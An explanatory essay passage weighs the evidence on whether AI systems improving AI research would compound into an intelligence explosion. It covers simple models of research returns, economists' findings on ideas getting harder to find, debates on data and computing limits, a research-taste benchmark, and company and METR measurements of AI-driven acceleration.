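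Yudkowsky describes three positions on the size of the return, k. One argument for k below 1 is that some problems take exponentially more work for steady gains. If w units of work improve a system by the natural logarithm of w, a million units bring a gain of about 14, and putting those 14 units back in adds only about 0.00001. An argument for k of about 1 is that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades while people kept reinvesting their discoveries. The argument for k well above 1 is that human evolution didn't need longer and longer periods to produce each gain in intelligence, and that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger brains or faster neurons.

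None of these arguments is based on a measurement of the return on software that improves software. The logarithm is an assumption, the economy has so far relied on people whose brains stay the same, and Yudkowsky calls his summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified".

### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

A simple model from the economics of research makes the question more precise. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research (all the research done so far) yields r doublings of software efficiency, which is how much useful AI work a fixed set of computers can do. It also assumes that AI does all the research, at a speed proportional to software efficiency.

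To double efficiency, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the research now goes twice as fast, so the time for a doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
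|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.7 times | 2.8 times | about 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 1.19 times | 25 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.89 times | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 1.2 times | 0.61 times | 2.5 years |

Research has diminishing returns in every row, since each doubling takes more of it than the last. In this model, an intelligence explosion would happen only because the researchers sped up faster than the problems got harder. With r = 1.2, the formula gives an infinite number of doublings within 9.2 years, which is impossible. The value of r would have to fall as software approached its limits, so a current estimate of r can't show how far the process would go.

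Published estimates of r are very uncertain. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. The top and bottom rows of the table show how widely outcomes could vary within that range.

Part of the difficulty is measuring how fast research inputs have grown. If software efficiency triples each year while cumulative research grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.2, but if cumulative research grows fourfold, r is about 0.8. The estimate can depend on whether one counts researchers, the computing power for their experiments, or some mixture.

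The assumption about research speed matters just as much. Experiments need computing power, so doubling software efficiency may not double the speed of research. If each doubling of efficiency made research only 50% faster, each would take 1.19 times as long as the one before, even with r = 1.2.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have found that progress has become harder in many fields. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), compared the rate of progress with the number of researchers. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. For the US economy, they found that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

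The results for chips imply a high r, although people often cite these findings as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Over those four decades, the number of components per chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of research, or an r of about 5, even though each researcher achieved far less than before. This estimate assumes that cumulative research grew at the same rate as yearly research, which is roughly true when growth is steady. The estimates for the whole economy imply an r of only about a third.

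Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with r above or below 1. Denser chips didn't make chip research explode, because the research still needed people, whose number grew by only a few per cent a year. If AI systems do most of the research, the number of people will limit it much less. It is still uncertain whether AI software is more like chips or more like the economy as a whole.

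### Whether data would run short

A self-improving system might also run out of useful data. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in September 2026 that data shortages would slow self-improvement but wouldn't stop it from accelerating. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, so forecasts based on it don't depend on a growing supply of data. Researchers can also reuse data in many experiments.

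Davidson takes data quality more seriously. Companies have improved their training data by filtering text, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from software people already wrote. Once AI surpasses the best experts, it will have to construct better examples itself, perhaps by thinking at length about each one. Davidson grants that this is harder. He also finds it plausible that much of the measured software progress came from better data, which would make forecasts based on that progress too optimistic.

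Another difficulty is what he calls the *paradigm tax*. Today's models learned about transformers from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a replacement for the transformer, no such material will exist for it. A few papers by the AI wouldn't be enough, because current training needs far more examples. An AI could therefore match people at today's research, change the field, and then fall behind them in using its own inventions. It could write the missing tutorials and exercises, but that would take time and computation.

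Davidson replies that these handicaps would be about the same at every stage. With r = 1.2, if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months. If each doubling takes 50% longer, the times become 18, 16 and 14.3 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

This reply depends on the handicap staying constant. If it lengthened each successive step by another 12% or more, the acceleration at r = 1.2 would disappear. There is some reason for concern, since R-Zero's labels for its self-generated data became less accurate as its questions got harder. But R-Zero's training method was fixed, whereas Davidson's argument is about systems that keep improving theirs. He expects better learning methods to offset the paradigm tax eventually, and would be surprised if shortages of data more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion.

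He also grants that limited data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and that it is unclear how much more sample-efficient the training of language models has become. His most important concession is that software might improve only half as fast if the computation for training stopped growing, because some software advances work better in larger training runs. That would halve r. If r fell from 1.2 to 0.6, for example, each doubling would take 59% longer than the last. Davidson accepts that this could plausibly block an intelligence explosion, but counts it as a shortage of computing power, not of data. His argument about data may therefore be right even if no explosion occurs.

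### Ege Erdil's case for a longer wait

Computing power is also central to the case for expecting slower progress. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), the researcher Ege Erdil argued that AI research needs both thinking and experiments, so a large increase in thinking alone would soon run into other limits. For example, if thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time, infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed.

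In November 2026, Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, well within the three decades that he and Tamay Besiroglu had discussed in an earlier interview with Patel.

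Erdil still expects progress in the meantime. He thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. An r below 1 would fit this forecast, since progress could continue for years without the sudden acceleration that Kokotajlo expects.

### Choosing better experiments

The shortage of computing power matters less if AI can learn more from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* with eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. In each task, one AI model designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, ran the experiments, so the scores depended mainly on the choice of experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI. The researchers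 also had 24 human experts attempt the tasks with the same coding agent and computing time, and compared the AI models with the best expert attempt on each task.

Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If an expert needs 40 hours of computation to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

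By contrast, the models' final scores, measured against the experts' results, doubled about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both trends can hold because results improve slowly late in a project. Suppose that doubling the computation cuts the remaining error by 16%. A model whose error is 16% lower at every point then needs only half the computation to match the expert's final result. Modest improvements in quality can therefore greatly reduce the computation needed, so the apparent pace of progress depends on which of the two is measured.

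Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in 540 final submissions by models, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. But the experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so this is only weak evidence that models are less original than people. These tasks may not reward invention, or 40 hours of computation may be too little for it.

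The experts were better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The tasks also made research easier than usual by giving quick and reliable scores. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the size of the drop is uncertain.

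TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 recent papers and concludes that people still have to make this choice. Nearly all the papers concern systems that improve against a fixed standard, and the improvements are strongest where a reliable verifier exists. Nothing comparable to a proof checker can reject a bad research programme before someone has spent time on it.

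### What AI contributes inside the companies

AI companies have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

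The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people at OpenAI. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. This choice was hypothetical, and the survey did not measure productivity. But if output is proportional to staff, the answer implies that 60 people with agents would match 100 without them, which would make each person about 1.7 times as productive. In interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that were discussed. However, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

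Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work.

The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out whether this help was speeding up progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined benchmark scale (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

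METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this a guess. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Other advances may have contributed, especially in late 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most relevant finding on whether knowledge compounds, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

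### Why a faster pace can take more work

These results are good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they don't show that each improvement takes less total work. If a company makes progress twice as fast by putting in four times as much work, each improvement takes twice as much work. At OpenAI, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, discussing earlier figures, points out that the company hadn't shown an equal increase in scientific output. Researchers were running more experiments, but they also had much more computing power.

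Sunehag describes a mathematical result that took little calendar time but a lot of total work. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved in 88 hours that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth force acts on the fluid. If all the agents ran throughout, they did 880,000 hours of machine work, or about a hundred years, which may be more than human mathematicians would have needed.

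More total work doesn't have to cost more, because machine work is getting cheaper. Pace and cost may matter more to someone who wants to know when powerful AI will arrive, but total work helps predict whether the acceleration will last. A company can run eleven times as many agents by buying or reallocating computers, but it can't keep doing that indefinitely. Once its computing power stops growing quickly, further acceleration has to come from software that improves faster than research gets harder.

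No company has published the data needed to apply Sunehag's stricter test, which requires each successor to make a comparable further improvement with less work. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of recursive self-improvement. For Sunehag's test, the companies would have to report the human hours and computation behind improvements of a fixed size, counting those spent on failed experiments, as well as success rates and running times.
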